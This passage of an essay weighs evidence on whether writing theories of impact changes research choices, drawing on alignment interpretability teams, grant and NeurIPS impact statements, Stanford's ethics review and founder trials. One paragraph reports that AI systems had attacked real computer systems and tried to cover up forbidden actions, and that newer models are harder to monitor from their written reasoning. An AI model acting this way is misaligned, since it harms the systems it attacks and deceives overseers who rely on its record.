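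A written pathway could also mislead a team that assessed the 100 curiosity-driven projects one at a time, because the team would find no convincing pathway for any of them, including the one that succeeds. But it could still write a theory of impact for funding all 100, based on how often such research has succeeded before. So Ngo's second premise is a better argument against demanding a pathway from each project than against thinking about impact at all.

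The examples of Newton and Darwin also have a weakness, because we remember them for the important discoveries their curiosity led to and have forgotten most of the equally curious people who discovered little. If nobody can foresee which research will matter, choosing by impact is harder, but that doesn't show that following curiosity is a good way to choose.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) uses Galileo as an example. Galileo improved the new Dutch spyglass and demonstrated it to the Venetian Senate, which saw its military potential and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help with them. Bau agreed and added a passage about Copernicus, who had proposed decades earlier that the Earth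 goes round the Sun.

In the corrected story, Galileo had no impact pathway, but he had a question that mattered to astronomy and an instrument that could help answer it. This version is more useful because it shows that researchers can choose carefully among questions without predicting what the answers will be good for. Bau also thinks about purposes, dividing the lab's research into detecting deception, helping people understand more, and basic science. Bau ranks helping people understand more as the most important.

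Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, worried instead that following curiosity can cause harm. Dai suggested that curiosity was the main driver of AI progress until perhaps the last few years, so it helped create the danger that alignment researchers are now trying to reduce. Dai would hesitate to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because they might solve the visible problems while leaving others that nobody has noticed. Dai's personal example was an early interest in cryptocurrency that might have done more harm than good.

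Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field paused that effort when it began scaling up neural networks to improve measurable performance. On this view, too little curiosity caused the trouble. Ngo admitted that it's easy to make history fit a theory like this in hindsight.

Some results from interpretability support both Ngo and Dai. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists cases in which studying neural networks led to better ones. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for seeing what a network responds to and found a record-setting image classifier. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text, led to improvements in a rival type of model. Ngo could point to these as useful results of trying to understand something, but they also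 made AI more capable, which is what Dai fears. A theory of impact that considered only possible benefits to safety would have missed that effect.

The DeepMind team had anticipated the objection about breakthroughs and thought it "might be true". It reported disagreement among its members and wanted some of the field to do curiosity-driven science. It argued only that, with so many researchers already following their curiosity, the next one would do more good elsewhere. The team said it was hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering, the kind of basic research it had moved away from, was really overcrowded.

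It also argued that persevering with great ideas is easier than working out which ideas are great. Its check after two weeks is meant to make people decide whether to continue, and would come later for research that is slower to show results, such as designing new kinds of network. This answers part of Ngo's criticism. A researcher can keep trying new approaches to a hard problem, but will have to defend an idea many times if it shows no promise for two years.

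The DeepMind team made an exception for Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and finds them little help during the research. The DeepMind team considered Lindsey's researchers unusually successful and thought they had good reasons to relax the rules, but doubted that many readers were in the same position.

A year later Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved closer to practical safety work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully, but now focused more on research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new kinds of basic research on how models think. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so they are harder to monitor by reading what they write. AI systems had also attacked real computer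 systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

If new models and real incidents led Anthropic's team to move in a similar direction within a year, DeepMind's team might well have done the same even without a written procedure. That weakens the case that the procedure made a lasting difference. DeepMind's theory of impact may have made the change happen sooner, which would still be an effect. But the teams weren't independent, since Lindsey gave DeepMind comments on a draft of its post.

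Ngo's objection is based on the assumption that reasoning about impact affects what people work on. If theories of impact only described choices that researchers had already made, they couldn't steer anyone away from a breakthrough. Ngo suggested that effective altruism had steered a whole generation of safety researchers away from aiming at scientific breakthroughs, though Ngo expected the full story to be more complicated.

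We should be careful about treating this as evidence, because Ngo named nobody who had given up a promising idea because they saw no pathway to impact. People who already prefer incremental work may simply find the language of impact appealing. Still, Ngo dislikes the influence of this reasoning and, unlike people who recommend theories of impact, has no obvious motive to exaggerate how well it works.

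### Can researchers know why they changed?

Even an honest researcher may be wrong about what caused a decision. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments on this in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked why, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the experimenters suggested it.

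Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, as an observer would. Their explanations are right when the true cause is also plausible. Among alignment researchers, "I realised that the pathway didn't hold up" is a plausible and respectable reason for leaving a project. A researcher who actually left because a friend was doing something more exciting might sincerely give the same explanation.

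Choosing stockings takes a few seconds, though, while leaving a research programme usually takes months of experiments and conversations. Researchers can remember many of these and sometimes have notes, so their accounts should be fairly reliable about what happened, such as Tan's failed search for refusal circuits or the Happier Lives Institute's survey. The accounts are less reliable about which of several reasons mattered most, and researchers can only guess at what they would have done without a theory of impact.

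Tan's explanations show how hard it is to pick out one reason. In the original post, Tan described disappointing results and called motivation the biggest issue. In the comments, Tan agreed with a reader that the crux was "short timelines", meaning that powerful AI might arrive before mechanistic interpretability could help. The post had not discussed when powerful AI might arrive. A year later, Tan described having struggled in the post to express much beyond a general sense that ambitious interpretability wasn't working out. These explanations may all be true, though the remark about motivation is perhaps the most believable because it is the least flattering. Someone studying the effect of impact reasoning could classify Tan as a strong example or as hardly an example at all, depending on which passage they read.

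Published testimony also leaves out most of the researchers who wrote a theory of impact, learned nothing from it and carried on. Some sceptics answered a direct question in the 2020 discussion, but the only people who replied were those who cared enough about planning to do so.

Researchers could give better testimony if someone asked them before they knew how things would turn out. They could rank the projects they were considering, write a theory of impact for each, and then rank them again. That would record any change without relying on their memory of the reasons. Some people would change their rankings just from looking again, so a comparison group would need to rank the projects twice without writing anything in between.

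## Performative writing: impact statements required by funders and conferences

Most of the alignment researchers who described their reasoning had chosen to think about impact, whereas many other scientists have had to write about it to win a grant or publish a paper. These compulsory statements come from sceptics as well as enthusiasts, so they avoid the main weakness of volunteers' testimony. However, many of their writers call them "performative".

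### Three complaints in one word

Calling an impact statement performative may mean that a researcher wrote it for an audience, that it exaggerates, or that writing it didn't change the research. People can easily confuse these complaints because an exaggerated statement looks like one that nobody took seriously. Only the third complaint is about what researchers work on, and it can be false even when the other two are true.

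An impact statement can change a project even when the applicant exaggerates to please a funder. For example, a chemist seeking money to study how a membrane filters salt might be asked who will benefit, and promise clean water for millions without believing it. To make the promise more convincing, the chemist recruits a water company as a partner. The company's engineers explain that salt isn't their problem and that bacteria keep clogging the membranes, so the chemist ends up using the grant to study bacteria.

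Conversely, a researcher can write an honest account of a project's likely impact, show it to nobody, and carry on as planned.

We call impact writing performative here if people write it for an audience and it doesn't change their choices. A performative statement can still be accurate, so checking its accuracy doesn't show whether it is performative. To test that, we would need to compare what researchers planned before they had to write a statement with what they did afterwards, ideally alongside similar researchers who never had to write one.

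Stories like the chemist's may be fairly common in Britain. For a January 2020 blog post, *Impact 'agenda' or impact 'phantom'?*, the sociologist Richard Watermeyer drew on conversations with academics and public engagement staff across the country. Some academics admitted filling in their impact statements automatically or leaving them to specialist ghost-writers. But many who already worked with the public said that having to predict their impact had encouraged "creative fictions" and also pushed them towards engagement, "and even research", that was sure to produce tangible results. Watermeyer thought this shift was for the worse, but he gave no numbers and no example of a project that changed.

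### What academics admitted about grant applications

For about ten years, Britain's research councils required applicants to explain in a "pathways to impact" statement how their research would benefit society or the economy. The Australian Research Council also asked for a short impact statement.

*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2017), the best-known study of these statements, draws on interviews with 50 academics in the two countries. A companion article, *Fear and loathing in the academy* (Chubb, Watermeyer and Wakeling), describes 51 interviews, probably the same set except for one. The interviews took place between 2011 and 2013 at two research-intensive universities. Research offices helped recruit mid-career and senior academics who had led or co-led grant applications, in fields from music to chemistry. Many had also reviewed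 other people's applications.

Chubb and Watermeyer's *Impact sensationalism*, a summary of the findings, quotes a British professor as saying, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." An Australian professor claimed that any academic who had never embellished an application would be in trouble with their head of department. Others saw embellishment as imaginative storytelling rather than lying. The pressure was worst in fields whose benefits were hard to see. The Conversation's *Academics admit feeling pressure to embellish possible impact of research* lists theoretical physics, aesthetics and literary theory as examples.

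The Australian Research Council's former chief executive, Aidan Byrne, replied that a few proposals did go too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could tell what was plausible. The interviews can't settle this, because they didn't compare impact statements with what later happened. The interviewees also weren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how many academics exaggerate.

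More importantly, the study didn't measure whether writing a statement changed anyone's research. It interviewed each academic for about 40 to 60 minutes about their views on impact, and had no record of what they had planned before filling in the form. "I made it up" describes how the statement was written, not what research followed. The professor who lied to get money for basic science presumably then did it, which would make that statement performative in the full sense, though even this is a guess.

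Some of the interviews, however, suggest that impact statements did affect research. More than two-thirds of the academics in the companion article used words such as "constrict", "limit" or "stifle" to describe how the demand for impact, along with other pressures from management, affected their freedom. They would have had less to complain about if they could have invented an impact statement and carried on as before. But they may have been constrained by a different requirement. Britain had also begun to grade universities on the impact of their past research, which counted for 20% of the assessment that decides how much core research funding they get. Universities had to submit evidence of this impact, so it was much harder to invent.

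Academics whose work already had obvious uses were mostly relaxed about the requirement, and one described it as bread and butter. They could write accurate statements without changing their research, so an honest statement isn't evidence that writing it influenced the work.

### Reviewers' tastes and the end of the British requirement

A requirement can steer applicants only if they know what reviewers reward. Lai Ma and three colleagues analysed reviewers' comments on the impact statements in a 2016 Science Foundation Ireland programme. The funder defined impact broadly, from links with business to quality of life, but the reviewers seemed to prefer short-term, tangible benefits. They also wrote more concretely about the activities that might lead to impact than about the eventual results. Some said they couldn't judge long-term impact because it depended on what the research found.

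An applicant who noticed this might choose a project with quicker benefits, or keep their original project and write about its quicker benefits. Ma's study doesn't show which happens, because it examined reviewers and not applicants' choices. Either way, the finding is discouraging for fields like alignment, where the benefit may depend on systems that nobody has built yet. Ma recommends that funders of exploratory research judge applicants' concrete plans for achieving impact, such as the partners they already have, instead of predicted impact.

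British reviewers were no more consistent. Holliman (2018), in *Pathways to excellence in public engagement*, described a review of the system at one research council, the Science and Technology Facilities Council. Researchers weren't sure whether they needed a good impact plan to get funded. Panels gave priority to what they saw as genuine research, so applicants rarely asked for money to carry out their impact plans. There was little sign that anyone actively managed the plans once projects began.

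In January 2020 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that oversees the research councils, announced that it would drop the separate statement from 1 March. An internal memo presented this as part of a drive against bureaucracy (Research Professional News, *Memo reveals plans to scrap Pathways to Impact and Summary Impact statement*). Publicly, UKRI said that impact had become a core consideration throughout applications and no longer needed its own attachment (Laegran, *UKRI: Impact is core to the research application process*). It also said that the statements had been of little benefit in funding decisions (University of Westminster, *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*).

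Some people wanted to keep Pathways to Impact statements. Fransman (2020), in *Removing pathways to impact could see research lose its way*, agreed that the forms lacked clear criteria, but argued that they made applicants think about who would use the research, what those people wanted and how to involve them, and let reviewers check whether partners had helped to design the project. Fransman expected that without the forms, funders would go back to judging academic excellence and fit with their priorities. Fenby-Hulse, in *Ending Pathways to Impact statements should signal the start of wider changes*, found UKRI's decision to drop the statements at odds with its mission to make sure that everyone benefits from research. A University of Oxford blog post, *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean...*, acknowledged that researchers often left the statement until last, but described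 it as useful because that was when they came looking for help. About 15% of researchers in Oxford's science departments used it to request money for public engagement.

That 15% is the closest thing to evidence of changed behaviour in this debate, and some of those researchers may have wanted to do public engagement anyway. UKRI complained that the statements didn't help it choose between applications, while Fransman defended them on the grounds that they helped applicants think. Both could be right, but neither side pointed to a project that would have been different without an impact statement.

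UKRI removed its separate impact statement in March 2020. Comparing the projects that researchers proposed before and after would have been a poor test of the statement's effect, because UKRI still expected applicants to cover impact in the main case for their research, and the pandemic disrupted everyone's plans in the same month.

### NeurIPS and the finished paper

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and the conference told authors that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement.

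In *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), then at Element AI, surveyed researchers about what writing a broader impact statement had been like. They circulated the survey through email lists, Slack channels and social media, and got 50 responses. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." About three-quarters of the respondents had submitted a paper. Most of those spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside the author team. More than 75% thought that reviewers had ignored it.

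Abuhamad and Rheault asked survey respondents whether the statement affected a paper's chances of acceptance, but they report no result on whether it affected the research. One supporter of the requirement wrote that it "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research", but none of the quoted comments mentions running a different experiment or choosing a different project.

Three groups of researchers looked at the statements themselves. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements from the papers the conference accepted in 2020. Their median length was 138 words. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable", and the rate ranged from 25% for theory papers to 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language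 model the company had already trained.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. A few authors worked through specific cases, such as the use of their method in parole decisions. Others wrote that everything depended on the application, or named a broad area that their work might affect without describing the pathway from the work to the effect, which a theory of impact would include.

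For 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory impact statement with a checklist asking authors whether they had discussed potential negative impacts. The conference also gave authors more guidance and allowed reviewers to recommend rejection on ethical grounds. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that only 32.9% of that year's papers discussed societal impact. The year before, about 90% had at least attempted a statement. So authors probably wrote most of the 2020 statements because the conference required them.

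Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 statements from 2021. In 11% of them, researchers proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in 2.2% (five papers) they had taken steps to reduce one. If the sample is representative, that comes to about 17 of the conference's 2,334 papers. If writing statements changed any research, it was most likely in these papers, although the researchers may have taken those steps for technical reasons and mentioned them in the statement later.

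A search through published papers will miss some effects, though. If somebody dropped a project after thinking about its likely harms, there would be no paper to find.

### Why a late statement does so little

Authors usually write an impact statement after choosing the question, running the experiments and drafting the results. By then, the statement can't change the project. It could still affect how they release their code or what they work on next. A researcher who knows a statement will be required could plan for it from the start, but in 2020 most authors must have been well into their projects when they learned of the requirement.

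In a 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica Hullman noted that technical researchers have no established way of considering ethical implications while they can still choose another direction. Hullman, who worked on two of the studies of NeurIPS statements, suggested moving the discussion into the related work section, which authors often write early, and having them cite existing criticism instead of brainstorming their own. But researchers usually choose a project before writing even the early sections, and Hullman wasn't convinced that the change would make much difference in many cases.

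By then, another machine-learning conference, ICML, had made impact statements even easier to ignore. It provided two sentences saying that the work had many potential consequences but none that the authors needed to highlight. Authors with nothing particular to add could paste these in and meet the requirement without making any decisions.

A commenter asked Hullman for evidence that impact statements had done anything except pad papers. The commenter proposed letting a random half of NeurIPS papers leave them out, then checking whether the papers' impacts differed a year later. Random assignment is a good idea, but this version would mostly test whether a statement can change the consequences of finished work. It would be better to choose at random which authors write statements and compare the projects they start next.

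### Stanford's review before the money

Stanford University tried asking earlier. In 2020 its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began working with a university institute that funds AI research, which agreed not to release a grant until the researchers had completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year, in which it considered 41 proposals. It works like this:

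1. Researchers submit a statement of at least a page with their grant proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how each one shapes the design of their project.
2. The institute judges the proposals on merit in the usual way and passes on the ones it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics read each proposal, one who knows the general field and one from a different background. They comment on the risks and on what the researchers plan to do about them.
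4. If the panel is worried, the researchers have to reply, sometimes more than once, before it recommends releasing the money.

The requirement to link principles to design was a response to early statements, in which researchers listed risks and then argued that these were unlikely. This is the same temptation the British academics described, except that people understate when asked about harm instead of exaggerating.

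In the first year the panel asked for a reply from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones. One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers, and that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would concentrate on those least likely to drop out. The researchers accepted a constraint on what they would build, promising to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present and to test it on diverse groups of students. Another team, working on sensors that detect stress at work, made a much smaller commitment, which was mainly to write something. It first replied by describing how it would protect its data, then agreed to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper it published.

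Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small projects, and 23 responded. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. If it influenced none of the projects that didn't respond, the share falls to about 38%. Among respondents whom the panel had asked for a reply, the share was 67%, not much higher than the 58% overall. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance, but its small size suggests that writing the statement and reading one set of comments may account for much of any effect. The survey can't separate the effect of writing the statement from that of reading the comments, because everyone got comments, and the panel raised new issues for 26 of the 35 projects.

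"Influenced" can mean very little, so the follow-up interviews are more informative. Four of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change they had made. Six said it was too soon to tell but expected an effect. Five reported no change. The last might have changed how they collected their data, but had already collected it by the time of the review, even though the review came before funding.

The biggest change involved a project on buildings and well-being. After a strong reaction from the panel, the team considered making privacy its main research question, with buildings as one application. Bernstein and colleagues count this as a changed research question, although the researcher said only that "we might flip our whole research approach". If the team made that change, the required statement and the panel's response to it clearly redirected the project.

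An engineer on another team said its members had taken the statement seriously because they knew a panel would read it and didn't want to be embarrassed by missing an obvious harm. So they spent two hours thinking of bad uses for their technology.

The evidence is self-reported, and it came from people whose funding had depended on the review. Bernstein and colleagues designed the review themselves, although they brought in outside researchers for the interviews. They acknowledge that they had no record of participants' earlier attitudes and that a few people had applied because of the review. There was also no comparison group of grantees who skipped it. The panel eventually supported all 41 projects, so the review may have redirected some but didn't lead the panel to block any. The review also asked how a project might do harm, whereas a theory of impact has to explain why the project is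 worth doing as well.

The review has since grown. Stanford HAI (2024), which funds the grants, and the review's organisers told America's National Science Foundation that it had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million of research. In a new example they gave, a team developing software to predict whether chemicals are toxic realised while writing its statement that others could use the tool to find poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for help, which led the review's staff to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. So the required statement helped start new work, though not work that the original researchers had proposed.

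But the submission contains no newer figure for how many projects changed. The review's page at Stanford University still relies on the first-year survey, and gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% around the 58% figure. A follow-up should be possible, because the original plan was to revisit each project in its annual report to the funder. Comparing what researchers promised with what they did would be much better evidence than asking whether they felt influenced.

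### Timing, feedback and consequences

| Requirement | When researchers write | Who responds | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK pathways statements | Before the project | Reviewers, inconsistently | Possibly the grant, but applicants weren't sure |
| NeurIPS statements, 2020 | When the paper is finished | Ethics reviewers, if someone flags the paper | Very little |
| Stanford's review | Before the project | At least two panellists, for every proposal | Release of the grant |

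Timing alone doesn't explain Stanford's better results, because the British statements also came before the project. A statement has to be written early to change the project, but that evidently isn't enough. Stanford's researchers also got specific questions from people who had read their plans, and some had to answer them before they could receive funding.

Money can have the opposite effect when it goes to whoever writes the most attractive statement. British applicants were competing for funding, so it was natural to promise more when asked about impact. Stanford's panel commented only after the institute had picked the proposals it wanted to fund. By then a researcher had little to gain from a better story, and changing the plan was often the easiest way to satisfy the panel.

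This explanation fits the evidence, but the comparison is loose. Stanford asked researchers whether the review had influenced their projects, and they said yes. The British interviews were about attitudes to impact, and Abuhamad and Rheault's survey asked about acceptance. If someone had asked 50 British grant-holders Stanford's question, a fair number might also have said yes.

Alignment funders could run either kind of process. An application form that asks for a theory of impact, with no feedback beyond the funding decision, is close to the British model and is likely to produce some of the same storytelling. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project was closer to Stanford's model, since its staff helped shortlisted applicants refine their theories of change before it awarded any grants. But those applicants were still competing, so they had a reason to make their theories more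 persuasive as well as a chance to improve their projects. A funder could encourage more improvement and less persuasion by choosing its grantees provisionally, then questioning them about their weakest assumptions before releasing the money.

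## Randomised trials that taught founders to state a theory

Business-school researchers have randomly assigned company founders to two versions of a course. They taught one group to state a theory of why their business should work and then test it, and counted how many founders in each group later dropped or redirected their projects. These trials come closer to randomising who writes down a theory than the impact-statement requirements did, because none of the funders and conferences chose at random who had to write a statement.

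Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits the researchers didn't measure, such as talent, savings and private doubts. Both groups also face the same economy. If more founders in one group give up, and the difference is too large to be chance, the course is the most likely reason. We can't make that comparison from alignment researchers' own accounts.

The theories have a similar form, too. A founder's theory links a product to a change in customers' behaviour, and that change to revenue. It depends on assumptions, such as that people will pay. A theory of impact often links a research result to a change in developers' behaviour, and that change to less risk.

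### What the two groups learned

*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) pooled four trials with 759 firms. The trials ran in Milan in 2016 and 2017, Turin in 2018 and London in 2019. Most firms were start-ups, but the London trial also admitted more established small companies. The researchers advertised a free course in general management, so a liking for theories wasn't what led founders to sign up.

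Everyone got the same number of sessions on the same topics, and each instructor taught both groups, at separate times. Both groups learned to fill in a "business model canvas", a one-page chart with nine boxes for things like customers, costs and sales channels. They also learned to collect evidence through interviews, surveys and A/B tests, which show different versions of something to different customers.

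The comparison group used the canvas to get an overview of the business and discussed it with other founders, as people usually do on business courses. The theory group also had to explain why the boxes fitted together and why customers should value the whole, then use that explanation to derive predictions that could turn out to be false. When the course reached surveys and experiments, the comparison group could use them however they liked, while the theory group had to use them to test their predictions. Instructors gave both groups real feedback, but told only the theory group whether a proposed test suited the prediction behind it.

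One founder in the London theory group sold consumer electronics. The founder theorised that customers know little about technology and only want their particular problem solved, so a shop should hide the technical details and advertise solutions instead of products. To test this, the founder advertised some memory cards as solutions for specific devices and kept advertising the rest as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better. Memory cards grew to a third of the business, at 5,000 a month.

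Camuffo and colleagues chose this example because it shows the method clearly, so it isn't evidence of how often the method works. A shopkeeper without a theory might also try new wording in an advertisement. But the theory gave this founder a reason to expect the same result with other products, and if the new wording had made no difference, that would have counted against the whole idea, not just one advertisement.

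### How many founders gave up

Research assistants phoned the founders about once every four weeks, for up to 16 months in Italy and nine in London. By the end, 34% of all the firms had given up their projects. The share was 9.8 percentage points higher in the theory group, at about 39% against 29%. This is a fairly large effect, since it means that about one in ten founders who took the theory course gave up a project they would otherwise still have been pursuing when the study ended.

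In the table, p is the probability of seeing a gap at least that big if the course made no difference.

| Trial | Firms | Extra share giving up, in points | Extra changes of direction per firm | Extra revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan 2016 | 116 | 3.5 (p = .647) | 0.26 (p = .021) | €10,799 (p = .125) |
| Milan 2017 | 250 | 9.6 (p = .044) | 0.01 (p = .860) | €1,517 (p = .136) |
| Turin 2018 | 132 | 15.8 (p = .084) | −0.47 (p = .194) | €3,254 (p = .027) |
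| London 2019 | 261 | 9.7 (p = .035) | −0.04 (p = .588) | €12,228 (p = .164) |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 (p = .001) | −0.05 (p = .486) | €6,999 (p = .030) |

On its own, the first trial showed no clear effect on giving up. With 116 firms, its margin of error was about 15 percentage points either way, so its result is consistent with both the pooled figure and no effect. A working paper on that trial, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making*, reported only that the theory group "do not drop out less". The three later trials, run in different cities and with different kinds of firm, all gave estimates in the same direction, which is the best reason to believe the result.

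The theory group also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average (p = .009), but this may only reflect that more of its founders quit. The average covers all 759 firms, including the two-thirds that never stopped, which presumably count as lasting until the end of the study, so each extra termination would lower it. If founders who quit typically did so 27 weeks before the end, ten more quitting in every hundred would lower the average by 2.7 weeks, even if those who would have quit anyway did so no sooner.

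Founders may also have differed in how willing they were to report stopping. The interviewers relied on founders' own accounts, and a course that treats dropping a weak idea as good judgment could make stopping easier to admit.

We can't tell how many of these founders were right to stop, because nobody knows what their companies would have earned. The theory group earned about €7,000 more per firm even though more of its members had given up, so the group probably wasn't abandoning its best ideas. But many firms earned nothing and one added nearly €1.5 million, so a few successes can change the average a lot.

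*Making business model decisions like scientists* (Novelli and Spina, 2024) analysed 261 London firms, apparently the same ones as in the pooled study. It used the logarithm of revenue, which reduces the influence of the biggest earners. The London theory group's revenue was about €12,000 higher when measured in euros but slightly lower when measured in logarithms, and neither difference was clear. The evidence that founders with a theory earn more is therefore much weaker than the evidence that more of them give up.

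### How many changed direction

The researchers counted a "radical pivot" whenever a founder made a major change to what the business offered or whom it served. Such a change is close to redirecting a research project. Most firms (59%) never pivoted, 24% pivoted once, 11% twice and 6% more than twice.

In the first trial, the theory group pivoted more often than the comparison group, but none of the later trials showed a clear difference in the number of pivots. The pooled difference was close to zero.

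Camuffo and colleagues then counted each firm's pivots. Founders in the theory group were 8.3 points more likely to pivot exactly once (p = .003) and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice (p = .001). The estimates for never pivoting and for pivoting exactly twice were too imprecise to interpret. The researchers concluded that a theory makes pivoting more focused. They say the first trial couldn't have shown this because hardly any of its firms pivoted more than once.

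The researchers' earlier working paper on the same 759 firms, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making*, reported in its abstract that the approach "generates fewer pivots" and linked this to better performance. The reported effect has therefore changed from more pivots, to fewer pivots, to one pivot instead of many. The last description fits the data best, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data, whereas they had predicted from the start that more founders would give up. The trials are therefore good evidence that stating and testing a theory can lead people to drop projects, but only suggestive evidence about redirecting them.

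### Doubt and search

Camuffo and colleagues explain the results with two mechanisms they call methodic doubt and efficient search. Both concern a founder who tries one idea at a time. The founder commits to an idea if its chance of success looks high enough. If it doesn't, the founder moves on to the next idea if that one seems likely to be good enough, and otherwise quits.

Methodic doubt makes founders want a higher chance of success before they go ahead. Once they have stated one explanation of why a business should work, they can see that it is only one of several and might be wrong. A founder who would previously have gone ahead at 30% might now want 40%.

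Efficient search means ranking ideas before trying them. In a made-up example, a founder's theory gives three ideas a 50%, 42% and 25% chance of working. The founder starts with the best. If tests lower its chance to 35%, it falls below the new bar of 40%, and the founder pivots to the second idea. If that one falls below the bar too, the founder quits, because the third idea is already below it. A founder with the same three ideas but no theory to tell them apart would give each about a 39% chance. That is above the old bar of 30%, so this founder would have reason to pivot to another idea whenever one failed.

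The trials hardly test this explanation. Better search should make founders less likely to quit, since they start with better ideas, while doubt should make them more likely to quit. Camuffo and colleagues inferred from the rise in terminations that doubt had outweighed search, but they could have inferred the opposite if terminations had fallen. They call for more direct tests.

Slides about the first two trials from the Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the research, predict that thinking like a scientist should lead founders to quit and pivot more if their idea is probably unprofitable, and less if it is probably profitable. The slides cite a finding that 84.4% of American start-ups fail within seven years, and so predict more quitting and pivoting overall. The prediction about quitting came true. A possible explanation comes from the Lab's record of a founder trial, probably one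 of the four, in which founders forecast their profits more precisely and realised sooner that very good outcomes were unlikely.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from having a theory. Interviewers scored every founder from 0 to 5 on how far they used theories, predictions and tests, and the theory group scored only 0.32 points higher. From this, Camuffo and colleagues estimate that one extra point would raise the chance of giving up by 28 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the course affected giving up only through the habits the interviewers scored. If the course also discouraged people, for example by reminding them every session that their plans rested on guesses, the estimate is too high. Across all the firms, high scorers were no more likely to give up than low scorers, although this could be because the most committed founders both scored higher and kept going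 longer.

### Testing with and without a theory

In the four trials, founders in the theory groups both stated a theory and tested it more strictly, so either practice could have made them quit. Agarwal, Bacco and colleagues (2025) separated the two in a trial in Tanzania, reported in *Does a Theory-of-Value Add Value?* They gave 151 people with agricultural businesses six half-day sessions on forming and testing hypotheses. About half, the theory group, learned to work out a theory first. The others went straight to testing.

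The course explained the difference with a fictional founder who wants to sell cooking gas to city households that burn charcoal. Without a theory, the founder turns each box of the canvas into a hypothesis and starts interviewing. The interviews show that families want to cook quickly and single people want cheap, easy meals, so the founder focuses on families. With a theory, the founder first asks why people still buy charcoal. They may not know that gas is cleaner, they may find it too expensive, or there may be nowhere to refill a cylinder. Each reason calls for a different business. Tests then show that people can afford gas but can't pay for a full cylinder at once, so the founder lets them pay as they go.

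Eight of the 76 people in the testing-only group gave up their projects, as did seven of the 75 in the theory group. These groups are too small to show whether the theory affected how many people gave up. The results are compatible with anything from about 11 percentage points fewer people giving up in the theory group to 8 or 9 points more. That rules out a very large effect, but when only a tenth of people give up, 8 points more would nearly double the number.

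In the four earlier trials, the theory course raised terminations by about a third, from 29% to 39%. The same proportional rise in Tanzania would have been about 3.5 percentage points, and Agarwal and colleagues would have needed around 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. So their trial leaves open whether a theory leads people to drop more projects than testing does by itself.

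They also followed 51 applicants who received no training, none of whom gave up. Only a third changed their business model, compared with about three-quarters of those who took either course. This hints that learning to test is enough to make people reconsider. But the researchers hadn't formed this group at random. Most lived outside the regions where the training took place, and they were more likely than the trained founders to be men and to have degrees.

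The theory group's profits rose by $1,494 more per project than the testing-only group's over the 15 months of the study (p = .008), in a country where the average income is about $1,100 a year. Its revenue rose by $1,548 more, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .148). These figures exclude four projects with exceptionally large sales, three of them from the theory group.

Before the trial, the researchers publicly registered their plans in the AEA RCT Registry's *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurship and Innovation* (2021). They named revenue as their main measure of performance and didn't list profit among the main outcomes. They also planned for 225 participants, including a randomly chosen group without training. Their strongest result, on profit, may well be real, but it needs repeating because they hadn't singled out that measure in advance and the trial was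 smaller than planned.

Agarwal and colleagues think the theory helped founders make changes that fitted together. 76% of founders with a theory and 72% of those without changed something about their business. But the theory group was about 20 percentage points more likely to change both something central, such as the product or the customers, and something operational, such as the sales channel. The researchers call these changes "coordinated", which overstates the finding, because the figure covers the whole study and the two changes could have come months apart. Within any one period between interviews, the theory group was only about 6 points more likely to make both.

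Part of the difference between the groups could also have come from the interviewers. Each one spoke only to people from one group, which stopped them from comparing the groups, but a few may have been quicker than others to note down a change.

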